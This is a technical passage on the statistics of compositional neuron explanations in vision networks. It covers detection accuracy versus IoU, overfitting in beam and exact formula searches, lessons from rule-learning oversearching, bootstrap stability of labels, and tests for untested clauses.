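Makinwa and colleagues then used detection accuracy in the search in two ways. When they used it to choose among the formulas in the beam, the formula was a single concept for 438 of the 512 neurons in ResNet-18. When they instead chose the formula by IoU and stopped the search once detection accuracy no longer improved, formula lengths varied more and 245 neurons had a single concept. They inspected those 245 by hand and judged that for 179 the single concept summed up what the longer formula had described.

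They preferred the stopping rule because detection accuracy under it correlated most closely with the network's classification accuracy. They measured classification accuracy on images that contained what the formula described and on which the neuron fired. Across neurons, its correlation with detection accuracy was 0.53 under the stopping rule, 0.49 with a fixed length of three, and 0.36 when detection accuracy chose the formula. With a fixed length of three, the correlation between classification accuracy and IoU was only 0.12. This suggests that detection accuracy captures something relevant to the network's predictions.

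But it isn't evidence against overfitting, because Makinwa and colleagues used the same ADE20K photographs for the search, the stopping rule and the evaluation. A rare concept can pass the rule by chance. Suppose the neuron fires on 80 of the 100 photographs that show a tennis court, and five other photographs show a canal. If the neuron happens to fire on all five canals, adding "OR canal" raises the detection accuracy from 0.80 to 0.81. Such cases are possible because they kept concepts with as few as five samples.

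The rule can also reject concepts that belong in the formula. Suppose the neuron fires on volleyball courts in 35 of 50 other photographs (0.70). It clearly responds to them, but adding "OR volleyball court" lowers the detection accuracy to 115/150, or 0.77, and the search may stop. When two concepts appear in separate photographs, joining them by OR gives a weighted average of their detection accuracies, so the result can't exceed the higher one. A neuron that responds to several kinds of sports field could therefore get a formula that includes only one. Makinwa and colleagues suggest that tolerating small drops might improve the rule.

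La Rosa and colleagues later kept the name "detection accuracy" but computed it over pixels, as the share of the formula's locations where the neuron is on, so their figures aren't comparable with the image-based ones. They recommend reporting several measures together because each has a weakness. La Rosa and Gilpin report detection accuracy beside IoU in their open-vocabulary work. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) notes that researchers still haven't agreed on which score to use. Whichever score they choose can reveal overfitting only if they compute it on photographs that the search didn't use.

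## Does a wider or exact search overfit more than a narrow one?

Beam width also affects how thoroughly the program searches. Mu and Andreas kept ten formulas at each step, later researchers often kept five, and an exact search in effect compares every formula in the class. The worst-case bounds are nearly the same for all these searches, because even a beam of width one could return any formula in a very large part of the class, depending on the photographs.

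The actual selection bias depends on how much of the class the program searches. With Broden's 1,198 concepts and formulas of up to three concepts, a beam of width one scores about 8,400 formulas, a beam of width five scores 53,775, and an exact search chooses from 15 billion. If all these formulas were equally good and independent, the winner's score would be too high by about 3.8, 4.3 and 6.5 standard errors respectively. With a standard error of 0.0026, the score would be inflated by 0.010, 0.011 and 0.017.

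Real formulas are neither tied nor independent, so a wider search may overfit more, but it may also find a formula that is truly better. Only experiments can show which effect is larger, and researchers have run them since the 1990s on a close relative of neuron formulas.

### Oversearching in rule learning

A rule learner looks for rules such as "if it has feathers and lays eggs, it is a bird". The conditions are like concepts joined by AND, and the class to predict corresponds to the neuron's mask. In *Oversearching and Layered Search in Empirical Learning*, Quinlan and Cameron-Jones (1995) found that searching more extensively for rules lowered predictive accuracy on many of the real-world problems they tried. They pointed out that this also affects methods that skip only candidates that cannot be the best rule, because these methods return the same rule as an exhaustive search.

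They proposed "layered search", which starts with a greedy search (a beam of width one) and widens it in rounds until a stopping criterion is met. Its rules were often more accurate than those from a greedy search or a moderately wide beam. Jensen and Cohen (2000), in *Multiple Comparisons in Induction Algorithms*, attributed both oversearching and overfitting to uncorrected selection bias.

Later work made the answer less clear. Janssen and Fürnkranz (2008), in *A Re-Evaluation of the Over-Searching Phenomenon in Inductive Rule Learning*, objected that the 1995 experiments had used only one scoring function and no truly exhaustive search. They tested nine scoring functions on 22 small and medium-sized public datasets, with searches ranging from a beam of width one to exhaustive search. They measured accuracy by tenfold cross-validation, which tests rules on examples that were not used to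 find them.

More search produced more accurate rule sets with two simple scoring functions, precision and the odds ratio, but less accurate ones with the more complex functions. Functions that already worked well in a greedy search usually gained nothing from a wider one.

Janssen and Fürnkranz also tried learning just one rule per class, which is closer to finding one formula per neuron. Exhaustive search helped with every scoring function except one they had trained on earlier rule-learning results. When precision was the scoring function, accuracy rose from 64.67% to 68.55%, although the average number of conditions grew from 6.8 to 9.6. With weighted relative accuracy, it rose from 68.14% to 68.81%. So a more thorough search can return longer rules that also predict better.

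Janssen and Fürnkranz suggest that measuring how good a finished rule is and recognising unfinished rules that could become good require different qualities in a scoring function. A function that is good at recognising promising unfinished rules guides a greedy search to good rules, but an exhaustive search doesn't need guidance and returns whatever scores highest. Valmarska (2015) describes a later proposal to use separate functions for refining and selecting rules. Makinwa and colleagues did something similar for neurons, using IoU to extend formulas and detection accuracy to choose among them.

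How would IoU behave? It wasn't among the nine functions. If $p$ is the number of hits, $n$ the number of false alarms and $P$ the size of the neuron's mask, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p}{p+n} \qquad\qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{p}{P+n}$$

A rule that covers a single example correctly has perfect precision, so a chance match on a few examples can give a rule high precision. Such a match does not easily produce a high IoU, because the denominator of IoU always includes the whole mask. IoU exceeds a target $t$ exactly when $p - tn$, a weighted difference between hits and false alarms, exceeds $tP$. The relative cost measure, one of the complex functions that lost accuracy, is also a weighted difference between hits and false alarms, but with different weights. The resemblance is too loose to predict how a wider search would affect IoU.

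Other results are mixed. Rijnbeek and Kors concluded from their study of decision rules that exhaustive search is worth considering as an alternative to greedy search in many problems. *Why Is Rule Learning Optimistic and How to Correct It* shows that pulling a rule's precision towards the overall rate of the class, a common remedy for inflated scores, only partly works. It proposes correcting the scores for the number of comparisons made during the search.

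### A limit on beam width for language models

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) derives a maximum useful beam width for a different task, in which a language model solves a problem in steps. A scorer rates each possible next step, and a beam search keeps the best partial solutions. With beam width $k$, each of the $k$ partial solutions gets $k$ continuations, so the search chooses from $n = k^2$ candidates.

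They model each candidate's score as its true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. One candidate is correct, and its true quality is higher than that of the other $n - 1$ by a gap $\Delta$. The best wrong candidate benefits from selection by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}$, as in the earlier bound for tied formulas, while the correct one is a single draw and gets no such bonus. The correct candidate keeps the higher expected score as long as

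$$\Delta > \sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}$$

Solving for $n$ gives the largest useful number of candidates:

$$\hat{n} = 1 + e^{\Delta^2/2\sigma^2}$$

The maximum beam width is the square root of $\hat{n}$, rounded down. A slightly better scorer allows a much wider search. The maximum width is 1 when the gap equals the noise, 4 when the gap is 2.33 times the noise, and 54 when it is four times the noise.

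Dalal and colleagues tested this on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, with three small language models and two scorers. The first scorer was the model's own perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability. The second was a separate model trained to predict whether a step is correct. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Trained scorer, width 1 | Trained scorer, width 4 |
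|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

Widening the beam helped with the trained scorer but not with perplexity. The drops for Llama and Mistral are only about 1.5 and 1.2 standard errors if we treat the two widths as independent. Dalal and colleagues didn't measure $\Delta$ or $\sigma$, so the experiment agrees with the formula for $\hat{n}$ but doesn't test its numerical predictions. They did find a sign of a noisy scorer, because in one subject the top two candidates differed by less than 0.1 in 44% of 2,770 selections by perplexity.

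The derivation shows that beyond $\hat{n}$, the correct candidate will usually lose to at least one wrong one, which is weaker than showing that a wide beam does worse than no selection. In the derivation's model, the correct candidate is always more likely to come first than any particular wrong one, so taking the highest score beats picking one of the same candidates at random, however many there are. If selecting by perplexity really lowers accuracy, the cause may be that fluent wrong steps get better scores than correct ones, which would make $\Delta$ negative.

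For neuron formulas, though, a narrow search may already have found a good formula. If it has, widening the beam adds mostly worse formulas, and $\hat{n}$ estimates how many it takes before the luckiest one's measured IoU matches the best formula's. Suppose the best formula leads by 0.01 in population IoU and the standard error is 0.0025. Then $\hat{n}$ is about 3,000. With four times as many independent photographs, the standard error halves and $\hat{n}$ rises to about $8 \times 10^{13}$, far more than the 15 billion formulas in the class.

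These figures are only illustrative, because formulas have a range of true scores and their errors are correlated. The source of the noise also differs, because the error in IoU comes from sampling and shrinks with more photographs, while a language model's scorer can stay wrong no matter how many questions are used.

### How the exact search works

An exact search for neuron formulas seemed impractical until recently, because scoring all 15 billion formulas at 0.005 seconds each would take about two and a half years for one neuron. At the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, La Rosa and Gilpin presented an exact search that scores only a small fraction of them.

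They first split the locations into those with exactly one concept and those with several. Let $I_1$ and $I_2$ be a formula's hits at the two kinds of location, $E_1$ and $E_2$ its false alarms, and $|N|$ the size of the neuron's mask. Then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{I_1 + I_2}{|N| + E_1 + E_2}$$

This is the ordinary IoU, but the program can now update the counts at single-concept locations without reading the masks. Joining a new concept by OR adds its counts to the formula's, joining it by AND sets the formula's counts to zero, and joining it by AND NOT leaves them unchanged.

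At locations with several concepts, the result depends on how much the formula and the new concept overlap, so the program calculates limits instead. Suppose the neuron is on at 100 such locations in a photograph, the formula covers 60 of them, and the new concept covers 50.

| Connective | Fewest possible hits | Most possible hits |
|---|---|---|
| OR | 60 | 100 |
| AND | 10 | 50 |
| AND NOT | 10 | 50 |

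The same reasoning bounds the number of false alarms. Dividing the most possible hits by the smallest possible union gives an upper bound on the IoU, and dividing the fewest possible hits by the largest possible union gives a lower bound.

The program also needs an upper limit for everything an unfinished formula could become. If two more concepts can still join by OR, it adds the two largest hit counts in each photograph, even if they belong to different concepts in different photographs. No real formula could do that well, so the limit is never too low. The search then runs as follows:

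1. Count the hits and false alarms of every concept, and calculate upper and lower limits for the formulas that could grow from it.
2. Discard every branch whose upper limit is below the highest lower limit found so far.
3. Take the branch with the highest upper limit. If that limit came from totals over the whole dataset, recalculate it photograph by photograph, which is slower but more precise, and put the branch back in the queue.
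4. If the branch can still grow, extend it with every concept and connective, and calculate limits for the results. If it is a finished formula, compute its IoU.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no branch could beat the best formula found.

The exact search returns the formula with the highest sample IoU among left-to-right formulas of distinct concepts, the same class that beam search explores. This holds because the search discards only branches that cannot contain a better formula.

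### Few formulas scored, many compared

La Rosa and Gilpin compared the exact search with three beam searches on 50 neurons of a ResNet-18, using formulas of up to three concepts and a beam width of five. Two of the beam searches are "informed": they estimate each formula's highest possible IoU and compute the actual IoU only for formulas that might enter the beam. The older one, by La Rosa and colleagues, uses rectangles drawn around and inside each concept's area to estimate how much two concepts could overlap. The rectangles reduced the average number of formulas it scored per neuron from 5,990 to 129. The newer one uses the counts described above. Each cell gives the average number of formulas scored and the time per neuron.

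| Search | Cityscapes, 25 concepts | ADE20K, 847 concepts | Broden, 1,198 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 in 0.08 s | 1 in 91 s | 47 in 5,768 s |
| Ordinary beam | 716 in 2.8 s | 37,979 in 450 s | 53,775 in 5,929 s |
| Informed beam (2023) | 121 in 10 s | 39 in 38 s | 43 in 102 s |
| Newer informed beam | 6 in 0.17 s | 10 in 12 s | 27 in 123 s |

The number of formulas scored is a poor measure of selection bias. On Broden, the exact search computed the IoU of only 47 formulas per neuron, but it used the same photographs to rule out the other 15 billion. It therefore returns the same formula, with the same inflated IoU, as scoring all 15 billion would. Likewise, all three beam searches return the same formula, so the informed ones save time without reducing overfitting. Quinlan and Cameron-Jones made the same point about safe pruning in 1995.

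Time is no longer a strong reason to keep the beam narrow. On ADE20K, widening it from five to 20 raised the newer informed search's time from 0.17 to 0.20 minutes per neuron. The exact search is still slow on Broden, where a layer of 512 neurons would take about 34 days on one graphics card, and testing a single neuron against 999 scrambled copies would take at least 67 days. The exact search also slows down when few locations have exactly one concept, as in the language experiment of Mu and Andreas, where every sentence pair contains many words.

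### How much the exact search changed

On Broden, the beam search of width five found the same formula as the exact search for most neurons. The last column of the table is calculated from the published figures.

| Network | Neurons with a different formula | Their mean IoU, beam | Their mean IoU, exact | Gain averaged over the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 | 0.0004 |
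| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.0007 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 | 0.0008 |

The exact search returned the same formula for the other 91% of neurons in ResNet-18, so it cannot have added any overfitting there. The gain over the whole layer is far smaller than the rise of 0.040 that Mu and Andreas got from longer formulas. Allowing more concepts therefore raises the sample IoU far more than searching thoroughly among formulas of a fixed length.

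The exact search changed the result most often in DenseNet, where the affected neurons had the lowest scores. When no formula matches a neuron well, many formulas have similar scores, so a beam search is more likely to miss the best one. La Rosa and Gilpin see little value in an exact search for neurons with an IoU below 0.04, and suggest running a beam search first and then using the exact search only on the other neurons.

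They also list the first nine neurons in each network for which the two searches disagreed. These are six of the nine from ResNet-18:

| Neuron | Beam search | Exact search | Gain in IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | balcony interior OR indoor control tower OR home dinette | (table AND dining room) OR balcony interior | 0.0126 |
| 87 | (alley OR corridor) AND NOT wall | (floor AND corridor) OR alley | 0.0117 |
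| 56 | (table AND dining room) OR lamp | (table OR chair) AND dining room | 0.0057 |
| 39 | (bed AND NOT black) OR pillow | pillow OR pool table OR swimming pool | 0.0031 |
| 41 | butcher's shop OR rubble OR meat | (pink AND mountain) OR butcher's shop | 0.0004 |
| 70 | bed OR ball pit OR pillow | (bed AND NOT brown) OR ball pit | 0.0001 |

The gain for the other three was 0.0001 or zero, so neurons 30, 87 and 56 account for nearly 90% of the total. Neuron 30 shows why a narrow beam can miss a good formula. Tables appear in all kinds of rooms, so if the neuron fires mainly on those in dining rooms, "table" alone scores poorly. Both "table" and "dining room" can then fall outside the first beam, so the search never tries them together. La Rosa and Gilpin found that many of the missed formulas contain AND or AND NOT.

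### Better formulas or a closer fit to the sample?

With 10,000 independent locations, an IoU of 0.075 has a standard error of about 0.0026, so the average gain of 0.004 in ResNet-18 is about 1.5 standard errors of a single score. Comparing the two formulas on the same photographs is more precise. Suppose each formula has a union of 10,000 locations and about 750 hits, with 140 hits unique to the exact winner and 100 unique to the other. The gain is then 40 hits, or 0.004, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{240}/10{,}000$, or 0.0015. If the formulas shared no hits, the standard error would be about 0.004.

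Even a gain of 2.6 standard errors would be weak evidence here, because the exact search picked the formula that scored highest on these photographs out of 15 billion. Averaging over many neurons doesn't remove this selection bias, because it has the same sign for every neuron.

The published gain could arise in two ways. In the first, the beam search returns a formula with a population IoU of 0.075 and misses one at 0.079, which the exact search finds, so the gain of 0.004 is real. In the second, no formula is better than the one the beam search returns, but the beam search has skipped a thousand independent formulas with a population IoU of 0.070. The best of these would score about 0.079 on the sample by chance. The exact search would then report the same gain while returning a formula whose population IoU is 0.005 lower than that of the beam search's formula.

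The examples offer a little evidence for each. For neuron 41, "meat" fits well with "butcher's shop", while "pink AND mountain" looks like a chance match that adds 0.0004. For neuron 30, the beam search filled its last two places with "indoor control tower" and "home dinette", while the exact search used the much more common "table". Scenes have few photographs on average, so a search can easily add one by luck. Across all 27 examples from the three networks, scenes fill 30 of the 81 places in the beam formulas and 23 in the exact ones. So a narrow search that can't reach a good AND formula may sometimes overfit more than an exact one, though the difference is small and some scenes are common.

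One clear advantage of the exact search is that its result does not depend on the beam width or on which concepts narrowly missed the first beam, so any remaining error comes from the data and the choice of formula class. La Rosa and Gilpin call the exact solutions the "ground truth" that beam search approximates. These solutions do have the highest sample IoU, but a different formula may have the highest population IoU.

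La Rosa and Gilpin measure IoU only on the photographs used for the search. Testing both sets of formulas on new photographs would take fairly little work. About 46 neurons in ResNet-18 have different formulas under the two searches. If both searches ran on four fifths of the photographs, the remaining fifth would hold about 2,000 independent locations per union. The difference between two formulas like those above would have a standard error of about 0.0035 for one neuron, but only about 0.0005 for the average over 46 neurons if their errors were independent. Even if correlations doubled or tripled the standard error of the average, a real average gain of 0.004 should be detectable.

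## Is the formula itself reproducible, or only its score?

Many formulas may score almost the same, so a formula's IoU can stay about the same on new photographs even if a search of those photographs would return a different formula. For example, on neuron 45 of a ResNet-18, La Rosa and Gilpin's beam search returned "(house AND NOT manufactured home) OR roof", with an IoU of 0.1632, and their exact search returned "(house AND NOT outdoor garage) OR roof", with an IoU of 0.1633.

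Suppose each union holds 10,000 independent locations, and 50 hits count for only one of the two formulas. Each IoU then has a standard error of about 0.004, so new photographs would probably give an IoU between 0.155 and 0.17. The difference between the two IoUs has a standard error of about 0.0007, which is seven times the lead. Even if the lead is real, the other formula would score higher on about 44% of new datasets. Making the lead twice its standard error would take about 200 times as many photographs. A researcher could report the IoU with some confidence, but not the claim that the neuron ignores houses with garages in particular.

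Some differences in a formula's wording don't matter. For neuron 91, the two searches returned "(pasture OR tent) AND NOT sky" and "(pasture AND NOT sky) OR tent", both with an IoU of 0.0611. A patch of tent isn't also a patch of sky, so the two formulas probably mark the same locations. In DenseNet-161, about one neuron in ten got two formulas that joined the same concepts differently and had the same IoU. La Rosa and Gilpin add that formulas with very different concepts can have similar scores. As one remedy, they mention returning every formula within a set distance of the best, though this makes the explanation somewhat harder to read.

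### Rerunning the search on resampled photographs

Yan and colleagues propose a way to measure how much the answer depends on the sample, which they call Bootstrap Explanation:

1. Draw $K$ bootstrap resamples of the images in the probing dataset.
2. Run the whole identification method on each resample and record its answer.
3. Sort the answers by how many runs returned them.
4. Add answers to a set, most frequent first, until the set accounts for at least $t$ of the $K$ runs.

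They used $K$ = 100 and $t$ = 95. If 70 runs return "house", 20 return "roof", 8 return "barn" and 2 return "tent", the set is house, roof and barn.

They tried this on Network Dissection and on CLIP-Dissect, a method that matches neurons with words using an image-and-text model. Both return a single concept per neuron. The table gives averages over neurons, and "set size" is the number of concepts needed to account for 90% of the runs.

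| Network | Network Dissection: most frequent answer | Set size | CLIP-Dissect: most frequent answer | Set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% of runs | 2.08 | 66.9% of runs | 3.11 |
| ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) | 91.3% | 1.34 | 51.2% | 5.93 |
| ConvNeXt-Base (a newer convolutional network) | 27.8% | 6.99 | 53.7% | 5.61 |

Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection is more stable on ResNet-50 because it uses the location of each concept. But it also uses location on ConvNeXt, where its most frequent answer came up in barely a quarter of the runs. This may be because ConvNeXt's neurons match no single concept well, so many concepts are nearly tied. The published figures include only the answers, so they don't show whether the winning IoU also varied.

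A high repeat rate can overstate how reproducible a formula is, because all the runs resample the same photographs. Suppose two concepts have exactly the same population IoU. Each would score higher on half of fresh datasets. But on any one dataset, one concept has a lead by chance, and the resamples vary around that lead instead of around zero. That concept scores higher in 75% of resamples on average, and in at least 95% of them for one dataset out of ten. The 79.2% for ResNet-50 is therefore not far above what two tied concepts would produce. Searching two separate halves of the photographs avoids this problem, because the two searches would agree only half the time if the concepts were tied, but each search uses half as much data.

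Nobody seems to have published such figures for logical formulas. They would probably be lower, because each concept in a formula is another chance for the formula to change. If each concept reappeared in 80% of resamples, independently of the others, a three-concept formula would reappear in full in 51% of them and a ten-concept formula in 11%.

Counting only exact repeats would also exaggerate the instability. It would be more informative to report how often each concept reappears, and to count two formulas as the same if their masks are nearly identical. The two formulas for neuron 91 would then count as one.

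For CLIP-Dissect, 100 reruns added only about 30% to the running time, because the program computes the activations once and reuses them. But a formula search has to repeat its slowest step in each rerun. With the faster beam search on Broden, 100 reruns would take about 3.4 hours per neuron.

### The coverage theorem

Yan and colleagues also give a theorem about the chance that the set contains the right concept. It assumes that the right concept is among the candidates and that its population score exceeds every rival's by at least some margin $\Delta$.

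The proof starts with a single run. If every sample score is within $\Delta/2$ of its population score, the right concept still comes first. Their union bound limits the chance $p$ that this fails. For IoU with $N$ candidates and $u$ independent locations in the union, $p$ is the solution of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/p)}{2u}} = \frac{\Delta}{2}$$

With 10,000 locations and $p$ = 0.05, the right concept needs a lead of 0.046 if the candidates are Broden's 1,198 single concepts. If the candidates are formulas of up to three concepts, the required lead rises to 0.074, which is about as large as a typical winning IoU. The lead for neuron 45 was 0.0001. The lead is zero if the candidates include both "water OR river" and "river OR water", so the theorem can't apply to formulas until someone merges equivalent ones.

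The second step counts runs. If the right concept is outside the set, it lost all the runs that the set accounts for, which is at least $t$ of them. If the runs were independent and the right concept lost each with probability at most $p$, then

$$P(\text{the set contains the right concept}) \geq \sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \binom{K}{i} p^i (1-p)^{K-i}$$

Yan and colleagues print a different sum. In their main text, it stops at $K - k - 1$, where $k$ is the number of runs the set accounts for. Their appendix uses the same limit but swaps $p$ and $1 - p$. The table compares the three guarantees for 100 runs and a set that accounts for 95.

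| Chance $p$ of losing a run | Main text | Appendix | Sum above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.7% | almost 0 | almost 100% |
| 0.05 | 44% | almost 0 | almost 100% |
| 0.10 | 2.4% | almost 0 | almost 100% |

In both printed versions, if the set includes every answer from all 100 runs, the sum has no terms and the guarantee is zero, even though enlarging a set can't make it less likely to contain the right concept. For small $p$, both versions give guarantees that are far too low, so the mistake doesn't create false confidence.

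The assumption that runs are independent is a more serious problem. With it, the sum above stays at almost 100% even if the right concept loses half of all runs. More reruns on the same photographs would push the guarantee still closer to certainty, which can't be right because they add no data. The first step of the proof applies to datasets drawn fresh from the source, but each bootstrap run resamples the same dataset. If that dataset happens to favour a wrong concept, most of the runs will repeat the mistake.

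Ties make this much worse. Suppose a thousand formulas are equally good and have independent errors, and we call one of them right. A set built from 100 runs with $t$ = 95 holds at most 95 formulas, so by symmetry the probability that it contains the right one is at most 9.5%. The set is still useful for describing how much the answer varies, but researchers shouldn't present it as having 95% coverage.

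### Clauses that the photographs never test

A formula can also come back unchanged in every rerun even when there is no evidence for one of its clauses. For example, "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room" excludes ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset has none, so this exclusion can't lower the formula's IoU, and no resample of the same photographs can test it.

La Rosa and Gilpin prefer the exact search's answer, "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", and say the beam search missed it because it can't revise earlier choices. But the two formulas have the same IoU, so the score is no reason to prefer either. The exact search's formula also implies that the neuron would fire on a ball pit in a dining room, which hasn't been tested. It reads more naturally, though, because it applies the exclusion only to flowers, which do appear in dining rooms in the dataset.

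Their exact search has a partial safeguard. It skips AND NOT when the formula so far never overlaps with the new concept, because the result would be the same mask under a longer name. This rules out "ball pit AND NOT dining room" but still allows "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", because flowers overlap with dining rooms.

We can check each clause by deleting it:

1. Write the formula out in branches, so that each exclusion applies to one concept at a time. The example becomes "(ball pit AND NOT dining room) OR (flower AND NOT dining room)".
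2. Delete one clause from one branch and find the locations where the formula's answer changes.
3. Count the photographs that contain such locations.
4. On held-out photographs, compare the IoU with and without the clause, using the same resamples for both.

Step 1 matters because a clause can look well tested in the original formula but have no effect in one of the branches. Deleting "AND NOT dining room" from the original formula changes its answer for every flower in a dining room, but deleting it from only the ball pit branch doesn't change the answer for any photograph.

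Step 4 can be conclusive only if the count in step 3 is large enough. If a clause were useless, and each photograph were equally likely to count for or against it, four photographs would all favour it by chance 6% of the time, and five would do so 3% of the time. A clause therefore needs at least five photographs to pass a test at the 5% level, even if they all favour it. A clause with no such photographs is best left out of the published formula or marked as untested.

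A concept can be relevant to the neuron even if deleting it lowers IoU only slightly. In "bed OR pillow", many of the pillows may lie on areas also labeled "bed", so deleting "pillow" has little effect on the score. Such overlap is another reason a formula's wording can vary between samples, because either concept can cover much of what the other covers.

### Do unique formulas mean specialised neurons?

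Mu and Andreas found that 97% of the three-concept formulas in use each belonged to only one neuron, and took this as a sign of specialisation. But that figure depends on counting formulas as different whenever their wording differs. Three neurons had the formula "sink OR toilet OR bathtub" and two others had "sink OR toilet OR countertop". These count as two separate specialities, although all five neurons seem to respond to much the same things.

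Chance could also easily produce the 97%. If 512 neurons picked formulas at random from a list of about 8,400 equally likely ones, about 97% of the formulas in use would each belong to only one neuron. The length-three class is far larger than this, with about 12 billion formulas. The same calculation for the 1,105 single concepts gives 79%, well above the actual 42%, so at length one, neurons share labels more often than they would if they chose uniformly at random. For example, "pool table" was the best single concept for 15 neurons.

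However, noise doesn't always spread evenly. La Rosa and colleagues found default labels in untrained networks that recur across many neurons, although the top 0.5% of activations may behave differently from the wider ranges they studied. The language experiment also suggests that winning formulas cluster on common concepts. It had almost four times as many concepts as the vision experiment, yet only 86% of its three-concept formulas were unique, and four neurons shared a formula that required a noun in the premise.

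The simplest check is to count unique formulas among neurons with scrambled masks. The reruns for a significance test already produce these formulas. If about 97% of them are unique too, the published figure is not evidence of specialisation.

A matching test would be more informative. For each of the 15 neurons whose best single concept is "pool table", a researcher could find a three-concept formula on half of the photographs, then score all 15 formulas against all 15 neurons on the other half. If the neurons differ only by luck, about one of the 15 should match its own formula best. If we treat the neurons as independent, four or more such matches would happen by chance only 1.5% of the time. The test doesn't require the second half to yield the same wording, and because all the neurons share "pool table", it measures what the other two concepts add.

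### When more photographs cannot help

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four problems that people often group together as fragility. Estimation error is variation due to the sample or the settings, including errors from not correcting for multiple tests. Misspecification means that even the best available explanation fits poorly. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The fourth is measuring something other than what the claim is about. Standard statistics deals with the first, and the paper considers non-identifiability the deeper issue.

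The near tie for neuron 45 is largely estimation error, since enough photographs would eventually separate the two formulas. More photographs from the same source would not resolve non-identifiability. La Rosa and colleagues ask whether a neuron recognises planes or only planes in the sky. If every plane in the source photographs is in the sky, the formula "plane" will keep its IoU on held-out images in either case. It would pass every test of overfitting but could still wrongly predict that the neuron responds to a plane in a hangar.

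La Rosa and colleagues hid everything in a picture except the parts that match the formula, and measured how similar the neuron's activations were to those for the full picture. A score of 1 means that the pattern of activations stayed the same.

| Network | IoU, one concept | IoU, three concepts | Masking score, one concept | Masking score, three concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
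| AlexNet | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The longer formulas raised the IoU in all three networks, but the masking score rose in only one. This gives no sign that the added concepts capture more of what makes the neurons fire. However, the evidence is weak because the differences are small compared with the spread between neurons (about 0.2). The masking also favours the single-concept labels, because most of them are scenes, and for a scene it hides nothing in a matching photograph.

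*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends narrowing the class of explanations when many of them fit the same observations. For neurons, lowering the maximum formula length would remove many tied formulas, but it can't add a concept missing from the annotations. For example, no formula can describe neuron 102, labelled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", as a detector of vertical rails.

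Even an edited image helps only if the rival descriptions predict different results for it. Mu and Andreas pasted a cradle into a street scene, and in some versions the network's answer changed to "fire escape". This change fits both the formula and "vertical rails", because a cradle has rails. The edit can also affect many other neurons that contribute to the answer. A better test would record neuron 102's activation on a cradle with solid sides and on a plain railing. If the neuron fires on the railing but not on the solid cradle, the formula is wrong, even if its IoU is reproducible.
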